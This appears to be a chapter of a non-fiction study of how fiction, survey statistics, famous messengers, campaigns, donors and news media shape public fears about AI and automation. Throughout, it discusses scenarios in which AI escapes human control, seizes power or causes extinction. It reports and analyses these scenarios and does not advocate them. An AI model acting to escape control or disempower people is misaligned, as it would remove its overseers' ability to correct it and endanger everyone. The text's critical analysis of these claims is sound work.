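Interviews can show how people use the stories they have read or watched. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half before the release of ChatGPT and half after. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

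The students described bad futures easily, often drawing on *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. One student described machines doing everything while people sat at home with no purpose, as in *WALL-E*, so films gave the students images of life without work as well as of robot uprisings. Their good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with smart homes and robots to wash the dishes. The question about a bad future may have led the students to think of films, but 50 of the 60 mentioned science fiction at some point without being specifically prompted.

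Most of the students thought the disasters in the films were unlikely or 100 to 200 years away, though they accepted that the stories contained some truth. They could easily picture a robot uprising and still thought it improbable, which counts against the theory that people judge an event likely because they can easily picture it. A few said the films' relentless gloom had made them more hopeful about AI.

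The students in the second group relied more on their own experience of AI and less on films. They talked more about misinformation, unfair decisions and lost jobs, which they could connect with programs they had used. Vicsek and Pinter warn that a small group of young, educated people in one city can't represent the public, but their interviews are consistent with the larger studies. Fiction gives people ready-made images of AI and makes unfamiliar machines easier to imagine, but its effect on what they expect or want is weaker and less predictable.

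Whether fiction also creates lasting fear is unproven. The only experiment here that questioned people again after two weeks used a friendly robot. The American survey lasted six months and found no general turn against AI among science fiction viewers, but it could not measure what they had absorbed before it began. Experiments on frightening robots have the same problem, because their comparison groups have also grown up with such stories. Researchers can test how one more killer robot story affects an audience, but they would struggle to find adults who have never heard of killer robots. One of the Budapest students had never seen *The Terminator* but still felt influenced by it.

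## How research estimates become numbers that everyone repeats

Films show what machines might do, but not how likely it is or how many workers it would affect. Researchers estimate both, and two of their figures have become slogans: that 47 per cent of American jobs are at risk of automation, and that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction. Both come from real studies, and people who repeated them mostly copied the numbers correctly but changed what the numbers referred to.

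### Forty-seven per cent of American jobs

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how many American jobs computers might be able to do. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a specialist in machine learning, both worked at Oxford. They used a US government database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation, and proceeded in five steps:

1. With other machine learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about, out of 702. They labelled an occupation 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.
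2. For every occupation, they took nine scores from the database for things that make work hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation.
3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns patterns from labelled examples, to predict the label from the nine scores.
4. The classifier gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne called anything above 0.7 high risk and anything below 0.3 low risk.
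5. They added up the jobs in each group in 2010. High-risk occupations had 47 per cent of US employment, medium-risk ones 19 per cent and low-risk ones 33 per cent.

The classifier computes a number f for each occupation, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns it into a probability. An f of 0 gives 0.5, and an f of about 0.85 gives 0.7, which is the cut-off.

Frey and Osborne tested the method a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labelled occupations and checking it on the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and another labelled not automatable, the classifier ranked the first as more automatable about 89 per cent of the time. This shows that the labels followed a pattern, but not that they were correct. If the researchers had misjudged how soon computers could drive lorries, the classifier would have learned that mistake and applied it to similar jobs, such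 as bus driving.

The result also depends on the cut-off. In a country with two equally common occupations, one with a 0.69 probability of automation and the other 0.71, a cut-off of 0.7 puts half of the workers at high risk. If the lower probability rises by just 0.02, all of them are at high risk.

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs that might appear. They gave the timing as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". The 47 per cent is therefore the share of jobs in occupations that computers might become able to do, not a worker's chance of being dismissed or a forecast of unemployment. But Frey and Osborne also call their scale of probabilities "a rough timeline" and expect computers to replace workers in the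 high-risk occupations "relatively soon", so readers had some reason to take the figure for a forecast.

The Oxford Martin School, which published Frey and Osborne's study, shortened the finding in its summary to "about 47 per cent of total US employment is at risk". The summary omits the cut-off, the vague date and the statement that the study did not estimate actual losses. The Global Trends and Future Scenarios Index, a policy database, copied the sentence into its entry on the study and listed the study under the region "Global", although all the data were American.

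### Counting tasks instead of occupations

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) wrote that such studies had fuelled talk of a "jobless future". (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries.) The economists objected that people with the same job title do different work. One bookkeeper may spend all day entering invoices, while another spends half of it calming clients and chasing missing receipts. A method that labels whole occupations counts both as at risk, even if a computer could replace only the first.

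Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks of individual workers in 21 countries and found that, on average, 9 per cent of jobs were automatable, ranging from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria. Since no country was above 12 per cent, the gap between 9 and 47 per cent must come mainly from the method, not the choice of countries.

The lower number also became a headline. The World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016) answered "Well, probably not" and reported that "only" 9 per cent of jobs were automatable. But the study behind that figure didn't predict job losses either. In 2018 another OECD paper, described in the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018), kept Frey and Osborne's cut-off of 70 per cent but allowed for differences between jobs. It put 14 per cent of jobs in 32 countries above the cut-off and called another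 32 per cent "quite" vulnerable, so a writer who wanted a large number could report the total of 46 per cent.

Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" ends between 2023 and 2033. They did not forecast mass unemployment, so the strong American job market of 2023 does not refute them. Their ranking of occupations is easier to judge. They considered scientific and creative work among the safest because it requires originality, and gave mathematicians as an example. Mathematicians still have jobs, but originality no longer seems to offer them much protection. In October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results obtained with AI, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses the profession's fears.

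### Half of AI researchers

The claim about extinction goes back to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a think tank in Berkeley, California, wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses (17 per cent), some of them partial.

The main question asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 per cent. Forty-eight per cent of respondents gave it at least 10 per cent, and a quarter gave it zero.

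AI Impacts also asked smaller, randomly chosen groups more direct questions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals, 15 per cent of those they contacted (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

| Outcome in the question | 2022 median (answers) | 2023 median (answers) | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% (559) | 5% (2,704) | 9% |
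| AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) | 16.2% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% (162) | 10% (661) | 19.4% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | Not asked | 5% (655) | 14.4% |

Two of the 2022 results could have produced the slogan. One is the 48 per cent from the main question, which 559 people answered, so "half of AI researchers" would mean about 270 people. Extinction was only an example of what they were rating. The other is the median of 10 per cent from the question about control. At least half of the 162 people who answered it gave a probability of 10 per cent or more, but they were rating extinction or disempowerment, not extinction alone.

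The median estimate was also higher for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI for any reason. This is illogical, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be chance, since different people answered each question, or that a more specific scenario might seem more probable. The same gap appeared in the much larger 2023 survey, which made chance a weaker explanation.

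AI Impacts lists five New York Times pieces from 2023 among the notable citations of the 2022 survey. The forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* restated the survey's finding as "half of us think there's a 10+% chance" of "our work" causing an existential catastrophe, and a commenter doubted that the data supported this. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin accused the physicist Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari of spreading the claim.

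In the 2023 survey, the share of researchers who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell to 38 per cent. On the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, the share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance ranged from 41 to 51 per cent, and it was more than half only on the question about control. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran another in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon".

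Many headlines about the 2023 survey used the median estimate of 5 per cent rather than the mean. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* left out the disempowerment that the estimate also covered and made the researchers sound as if they agreed. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called 5 per cent the "average estimate", although the mean was about three times as high. If five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 20 and 60 per cent, the median is 5 and the mean is about 17, but only one of them thinks the chance is 5 per cent. A 2025 headline in The Times, which Grace includes in a list of press coverage, was "Experts predict AI will lead to the extinction of humanity", with no number.

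### What the surveys can support

Most of the invited researchers never answered, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that the result did not come from a few committed worriers. Grace concedes that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary, because some respondents had other catastrophes in mind.

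The wording of survey questions is a bigger problem. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. A journalist could accurately report either date. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. People who first saw the odds of rare events, such as dying by lightning, gave the lower estimates.

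Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard audience that answered almost the same question as the researchers. The audience's median before the event was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median, probably in large part because people who attend such events are already concerned.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities because this treats them as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. In summer 2024 they asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use, 9 per cent for misinformation and 7 per cent for jobs. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, which the team counted separately. The final sample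 of 4,260 was about 4 per cent of the people invited, so non-response is at least as much of a problem for this survey.

Their result also became a slogan, this time a reassuring one, when Karanam answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". The survey measured how salient the threat was to researchers, not whether they believed in it, so it doesn't contradict the earlier estimates.

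### From private shorthand to headline

*P(doom)* is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The name imitates probability notation, in which P(A) means the probability of event A. The programmer Tim Tyler was apparently the first to use it, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum where people discussed the takeover argument. It remained shorthand, and partly a dark joke, among people who knew the arguments. In the San Francisco Bay Area, "What's your p(doom)?" became a conversation starter at parties.

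The term became prominent in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning the public. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes how millions of people then learned that researchers routinely make such estimates.

Readers of a list of estimates can't ask what each person means by "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven people's estimates, from less than 0.01 per cent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that definitions of doom vary. The safety researcher Paul Christiano is listed at 46 per cent. In 2023 he put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future at roughly 50 per cent, but the chance of extinction at about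 20 per cent.

Estimates can also rest on different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* compares two from autumn 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Suppose someone agrees with Williams but thinks regulation is as likely as not and would cut the risk to 10 per cent. Their overall estimate would be 40 per cent, lower than Irving's.

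People outside the laboratories tend to hear such numbers as failure rates. Axios notes that researchers may use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and compares its effect on the public to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before take-off. Airlines can calculate a crash rate from millions of flights, and one more flight will hardly change it. No such record exists for superintelligence, so a researcher's 10 per cent expresses how convincing he or she finds a set of arguments, and a good counterargument could halve it.

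Knowing this should make listeners less sure of the number, but not necessarily less worried. If an engineer sincerely believed, without any crash data, that a plane had a one-in-ten chance of crashing, a passenger would be sensible to stay on the ground. The passenger would also have good reason to ask how the engineer reached that figure and whether other engineers agreed.

### Why people keep the number and drop the conditions

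A single figure fits in a headline, even though the question behind it may take a paragraph to state. Writing that researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 per cent also seems more neutral than writing that AI might kill everyone, because the reporter appears only to pass on a measurement. The conditions attached to an estimate usually appear in separate sentences, so a writer can leave them out without changing the number or noticing that its meaning has changed.

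Vague words cause problems too. Two researchers may both call the risk "serious" when one means 1 per cent and the other 60 per cent, and they may not discover that they disagree until they give numbers. Researchers also found the fall from 48 to 38 per cent by asking the same question in 2022 and 2023, and it would have been hard to detect in essays and interviews. In the FAQ, Grace argues that the surveys disproved a common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Governments must also act on some guess about the future, even if they never state it.

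The guesses can still be wrong. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Grace advises treating the estimates as rough and responding with urgent, more careful study of the risks instead of acting on the exact numbers.

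## How experts, celebrities, campaigns and companies carry the warnings

The success of a warning depends partly on who gives it. When Bill Joy warned about intelligent robots in 2000, Ray Kurzweil attributed the attention it received to Joy's credibility. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk brought the fear of machine takeover to a much larger audience, and campaign groups, wealthy donors and the companies that build AI have since joined them. Some of these people and groups stood to gain from the attention, so critics ask whether they spread the fear because they believed it or because it was useful to them.

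### Between a hazard and the public

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why some hazards that specialists consider minor cause great alarm, while people ignore others that are far more dangerous. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania probably killed nobody, but it devastated the company that ran the plant, led to stricter rules and turned more people against nuclear power. Yet people took little interest in the dangers of radon gas in their homes or of driving without a seat belt.

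The explanation that Kasperson and colleagues propose, *social amplification of risk*, starts from the fact that people rarely experience such hazards themselves. They hear about them from scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends. Each of these "stations" can strengthen or weaken the signal, roughly as follows:

1. It notices some of the information that reaches it and ignores the rest.
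2. It works out what the information means, often with the help of mental shortcuts.
3. It judges the risk by its own values and by the opinions of friends or colleagues.
4. It passes on a new message, or acts to accept or reduce the risk.

The next person or group to relay a warning receives only the latest version, so small changes can add up. The public's response then has further effects. In the 1980s, Switzerland ordered 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese to be burned because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than 25 per cent.

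Kasperson and colleagues expected a message to grow stronger if people hear it often, if experts argue about it, if it is dramatic, or if it comes with a powerful image such as a mushroom cloud. The source also matters, since people may listen to a group of Nobel laureates but discount a press release from the nuclear industry. Some events also alarm people because of what they seem to reveal. If an official resigns on grounds of conscience, people may conclude that the managers are hiding something. A train crash that kills many people, by contrast, may cause little lasting worry because people understand trains.

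The framework describes what can happen to a warning but can't predict which warnings will grow. A critic at the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, points out that its central metaphor is ambiguous, since "amplified" could mean that people are talking about a risk more or that the risk itself has increased. The word also suggests that there is a correct level of alarm, although Kasperson and colleagues deny that anyone can separate a "true" risk from a socially distorted one. Machine takeover has no accident record to compare with the public's alarm, so the framework can't show whether the alarm is too great or too small.

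### A fear that grew without a disaster

Most of the examples in the 1988 paper begin with a leak, a spill or a contaminated product. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman (2020) applied the framework to AI, which had not yet caused a disaster. They studied tweets about AI from 2007 to 2018 and found that, from the last quarter of 2014, people who associated AI with risk mostly meant existential risk. They attribute this to experts' public statements. Musk gave his best-known warning in October 2014, and Hawking told the BBC that December that AI could end the human race.

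The timing is consistent with the speakers having caused the change, but doesn't prove it. Neri and Cozman did not trace how messages passed from one account to another. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had also come out a few months earlier, and Musk had recommended it to his followers, so the study can't separate the famous speakers' influence from the book's.

The finding also concerns what Twitter users meant by the risk of AI, not how much they worried about it. *Tweeting AI* (2018) reports that tweets about AI were generally more positive than other tweets, and that ordinary users were more positive than experts. Many people may have enjoyed the technology and thought of extinction when somebody mentioned its dangers.

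### Hawking, Musk and the limits of fame

In spring 2014 The Independent published an article on AI by Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The headline named only Hawking, the most famous of the four. They began with *Transcendence*, a film about superhuman AI then in cinemas, and warned readers not to dismiss the idea as science fiction. They then summarised I. J. Good's argument about machines that improve their own design. They wrote that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, people would not just promise to leave the lights on, but that this was more or less how people were responding to AI.

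The article said that dismissing the idea of highly intelligent machines could be "our worst mistake in history". The Daily Dot complained that a viral headline had Hawking saying that AI itself could be the mistake. The headline writer kept the striking words but changed what they referred to, as did many people who repeated the 47 per cent figure for jobs.

The authors also complained that few people outside four non-profit institutes were doing serious research on the subject. Three of the four authors sat on the advisory board of one of these institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014), and Tegmark had co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute. The biographical notes under the article listed their academic posts and honours but not these connections. The omission doesn't affect whether the argument is right, but readers who took the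 four for disinterested outsiders were partly mistaken.

Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, answering audience questions at MIT, he guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He then compared AI developers to a man in a story who summons a demon, sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it. He also called for international regulation, but *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) put the demon in its headline and mentioned regulation only in the fourth paragraph. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* compared Musk to the film hero Iron Man and said that the world listens when such a man worries.

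In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) calls people like Hawking and Musk "expanding experts", who use the standing they gained from undoubted expertise in one field to speak about another. Galanos followed their statements in the press from 2014 to 2018 and traced their influence to policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. AI specialists were largely absent from the debate.

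Neri and Cozman credit experts with spreading the fear, whereas Galanos doubts that the speakers were experts on AI. Both can be right if the public responds to speakers' prestige without checking what earned it. But Galanos's objection doesn't apply to Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. It also depends on AI specialists being the right people to ask. An engineer who builds face-recognition software doesn't necessarily learn from that work whether a superintelligence would seize power.

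### The spring of 2023

By 2023 prominent AI researchers were giving the warning themselves. In March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" and then whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It raised both unemployment and takeover but did not explain how one might lead to the other.

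Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed the call for a pause, but few people at the leading AI companies did. *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) described the institute as funded and advised by Musk.

On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research had helped make deep learning possible, announced that he had left Google. Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger had already raised alarms, but Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) noted that insiders' concerns were attracting particular attention. Critics could not easily accuse Hinton of misunderstanding the technology, and he had given up a job to speak, though at 75 he probably sacrificed less than a younger researcher would have.

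Hinton said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google" (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). He denied resigning to criticise the company. Kasperson and colleagues' account suggests he needed to deny it because many people take a resignation as an accusation, whatever the person intends. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in 2026 invited the same reading.

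Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the organisers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached the laboratories, where employees added their signatures. This order could start a *cascade*, in which people adopt or repeat a belief because they see that others have. An employee who might have hesitated to sign alone could see that Hinton had already signed. But the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that many people had long expressed such concerns in private.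 If so, the famous names made it easier for employees to say publicly what they already believed.

The statement was short because Hendrycks wanted people who disagreed about the details to be able to sign it, and he thought a list of 30 proposals would dilute the message. A signature therefore shows little about what the signatory wanted done. The organisers made a stronger claim when they announced the statement. The statement compares AI with nuclear war as a priority, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War". Someone could think nuclear war much more likely and still sign the statement, believing that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction deserves attention.

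### A book, a proposed ban and a test of messages

The campaign's demands grew stronger in 2025. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop companies from building one. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and each could reach people who might have ignored the others.

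| Text | Organiser | Signatures | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Over 30,000 | A pause of at least six months on the most powerful systems |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Over 350 at release | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Over 134,000 | A ban until two conditions are met |

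The signature totals are a poor measure of support, because the organisers of the shortest list sought experts and executives, while the public could sign the others.

Other campaigners doubted that talk of extinction would move the public at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no experience of anything like a takeover. They think a message as blunt as the book's title may catch people's attention but then make them dismiss it.

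The test shows which messages did worst, but not why. It also doesn't show that the book or the statements failed, because a warning that leaves most people unmoved can still influence a few officials or researchers. But the result gives people who fear takeover a reason to talk about unemployment, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. They hope campaigns about everyday worries will create demand for rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

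### Money behind the warnings and against them

A few rich donors have supplied much of the money for gathering signatures and testing messages. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* names three as the biggest: the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who made a fortune in cryptocurrency and was later convicted of fraud. The article credits them with the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, and reports that the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency gift worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021.

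The writer, a critic of the campaigns, connects this money to two overlapping movements. *Effective altruists* try to direct money and careers where they will do the most good, and many have concluded that even a small chance of human extinction justifies spending large sums to prevent it. *Rationalists*, who gathered around the forum LessWrong, study how to reason well, and their leading writers consider advanced AI a threat to humanity. Donors linked to effective altruism have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety through research grants, scholarships and think tanks.

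Money helps explain why the warnings are so well organised, but it explains less about why anyone believes them. Yudkowsky was writing about the danger in the early 2000s, long before most of these gifts. Donors who sincerely fear extinction would fund the same groups as donors with a hidden motive. Funding can still distort the debate by paying many people to develop one side of an argument and few to look for its flaws.

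The opposing side also has money. Trippenbach and colleagues describe new American political funds, known as super PACs, that aim to elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI. Freethink's critic calls the 2023 alarm "mass hysteria", and other critics use the term *technopanic*, meaning a public fear of new technology out of proportion to its dangers. The article advises journalists who report a warning to ask who is giving it, which ideas shaped it and who is paying, which are good questions to ask about reassurances too.

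Other critics worry about AI's present harms and think talk of extinction distracts from them. Schneier on Security (2023) uses the historian David C. Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have instead of today's real ones. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They would rather people studied who owns AI and how institutions use it.

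Both groups of critics object to the warnings, but they disagree about how the fear affects the AI industry. Those who speak of technopanic think it hurts the industry by inviting harsh laws, while many who worry about present harms think it helps the industry by drawing attention away from those harms.

Researchers have tested part of the second claim. The University of Zurich describes a study in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi exposed people to warnings of AI catastrophe and found that they remained just as alert to AI's present harms. This is good evidence that people who worry about one need not worry less about the other. But the study did not measure how legislators divide their limited hearing time.

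### Is fear good for business?

In March 2023 the columnist Brian Merchant argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* that the companies selling AI want people to fear it. A manager who believes a product is powerful enough to end the world may buy it before a competitor does. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes him as saying that frightening customers doesn't matter "when what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises".

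Critics also suspected that companies used the fear to shape regulation. When the executives signed the extinction statement that May, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the publicity might be linked to their calls for new rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation and then helped write it.

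Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just told senators that the technology could "go quite wrong", and he supported government licences for makers of the largest models. Licences can protect established companies. If complying with one cost $20 million a year, a company with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of its sales on it, while a start-up with sales of $10 million could not afford it. A contributor to Scientific American accused the laboratories of using talk of existential risk to steer regulators away from real dangers and towards imaginary ones.

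These arguments show that companies could profit from the fear, but not that profit was their motive. An executive who sincerely expected a catastrophe might also call for licensing. Private messages in which executives dismissed the danger they described in public would be much stronger evidence of a profit motive.

Musk's record shows how hard it is to separate belief from business interest. Soon after he signed the letter calling for a pause, the press reported that he was backing a rival to ChatGPT. He later sued OpenAI, which he had helped found in 2015, and told the jury at the 2026 trial that AI "could kill us all" (Roytburg, 2026). The judge told Musk's lawyer it was "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field "despite these risks", according to TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die*.

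But Musk had given the same warning in 2014, before OpenAI existed. He was already an investor in an AI company by then, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. In court he said he had wanted OpenAI to be a "counterpoint" to Google, which is consistent with either fear of a dangerous monopoly or a desire for a share of the market.

The dates also suggest that the fear did not begin as marketing. Samuel Butler, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had no AI products to sell, and the article by Hawking and his colleagues appeared a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic. The fear helped to create the companies. In 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. Habryka has reason to exaggerate the forum's importance, but Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was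 among its early contributors. Companies can still use the fear in their advertising, even if it is old and sincere.

Many of the messengers also had no AI product to promote. Hawking worked on black holes, and Hinton left a company that sold AI. Independent speakers can still have a financial interest, since campaign groups need donations and researchers need grants. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers paid Stuart Russell $5,000 an hour as an expert witness at the 2026 trial. But Russell had already been giving much the same warning for at least twelve years, so the fee can't explain why he first gave it.

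Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them, because an executive who signs one for the publicity can't control what campaigners do next. Roose noted that the executives who signed the extinction statement were unusual in wanting tighter regulation of a technology they were racing to build. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement, later helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests and made large technology companies legally liable, according to Bareis and colleagues. The governor rejected the bill.

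Critics can also accuse a company of hypocrisy more easily if it has warned of the danger than if it has never mentioned it, as the judge's remark about Musk shows. These drawbacks don't rule out marketing as a motive, since a marketing strategy can backfire, but they make fear a risky way to sell a product.

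## How news media select and frame stories about AI

When a scientist warns about AI, an editor decides whether to run the story and a reporter decides what to stress. Research on how such choices influence people's priorities began with a study of an American election, long before the news media regularly covered AI.

### Chapel Hill, 1968

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw taught journalism at the University of North Carolina in Chapel Hill. During the 1968 presidential campaign they tested whether local voters cared about the same issues as the news. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, published in 1972, describe four steps:

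1. They picked names at random from the lists of registered voters in five precincts and interviewed 100 people who had not definitely decided how to vote, since these people were probably the most open to campaign news.
2. They asked each person which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying.
3. Over roughly the same weeks, they collected political stories from the nine newspapers, magazines and television networks that supplied almost all of the town's political news.
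4. They sorted the answers and the stories into 15 categories and compared the totals.

They measured the match with a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between voters' concerns and the issues covered was 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because there were only a few main issues. Foreign policy took up 10 per cent of the prominent stories and law and order 6 per cent, while fiscal policy, welfare and civil rights had 2 per cent each. Voters who put foreign policy and law and order well ahead of the rest would have produced a high correlation. The correlation also varied between sources, from 0.30 for prominent stories in Time and Newsweek to 0.96 for those in the New York Times.

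McCombs and Shaw also examined whether voters had noticed only the news about their favourite candidate, by looking separately at the 45 people who leaned towards one. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities matched political news as a whole more closely than news about their own party.

The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". The Chapel Hill results fit this remark, but McCombs and Shaw admitted that their correlations could not prove it.

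### Does the news lead or follow?

Newspapers and voters might both have been responding directly to the Vietnam War and crime. McCombs and Shaw answered that few voters see a presidential candidate in person, so they have to follow a campaign through the news. Most of what people hear from friends also comes from the news.

News coverage explains public concern about machine takeover better than concern about unemployment. Nobody has experienced a takeover, so almost everything people know about it comes from the media, fiction or other people. Workers who have lost their jobs consider unemployment important without having to read about it, though news coverage may be why they blame AI rather than their employer's poor sales.

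Later researchers found the same pattern in many places. McCombs reports that most comparisons between the news agenda and the public's give correlations of 0.50 or more, and that the correlation between American news magazines and opinion polls across the 1960s was 0.78. But a decade after the Chapel Hill paper, *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* called the result of this research "considerable confusion", partly because researchers still disagreed about which agenda was influencing the other.

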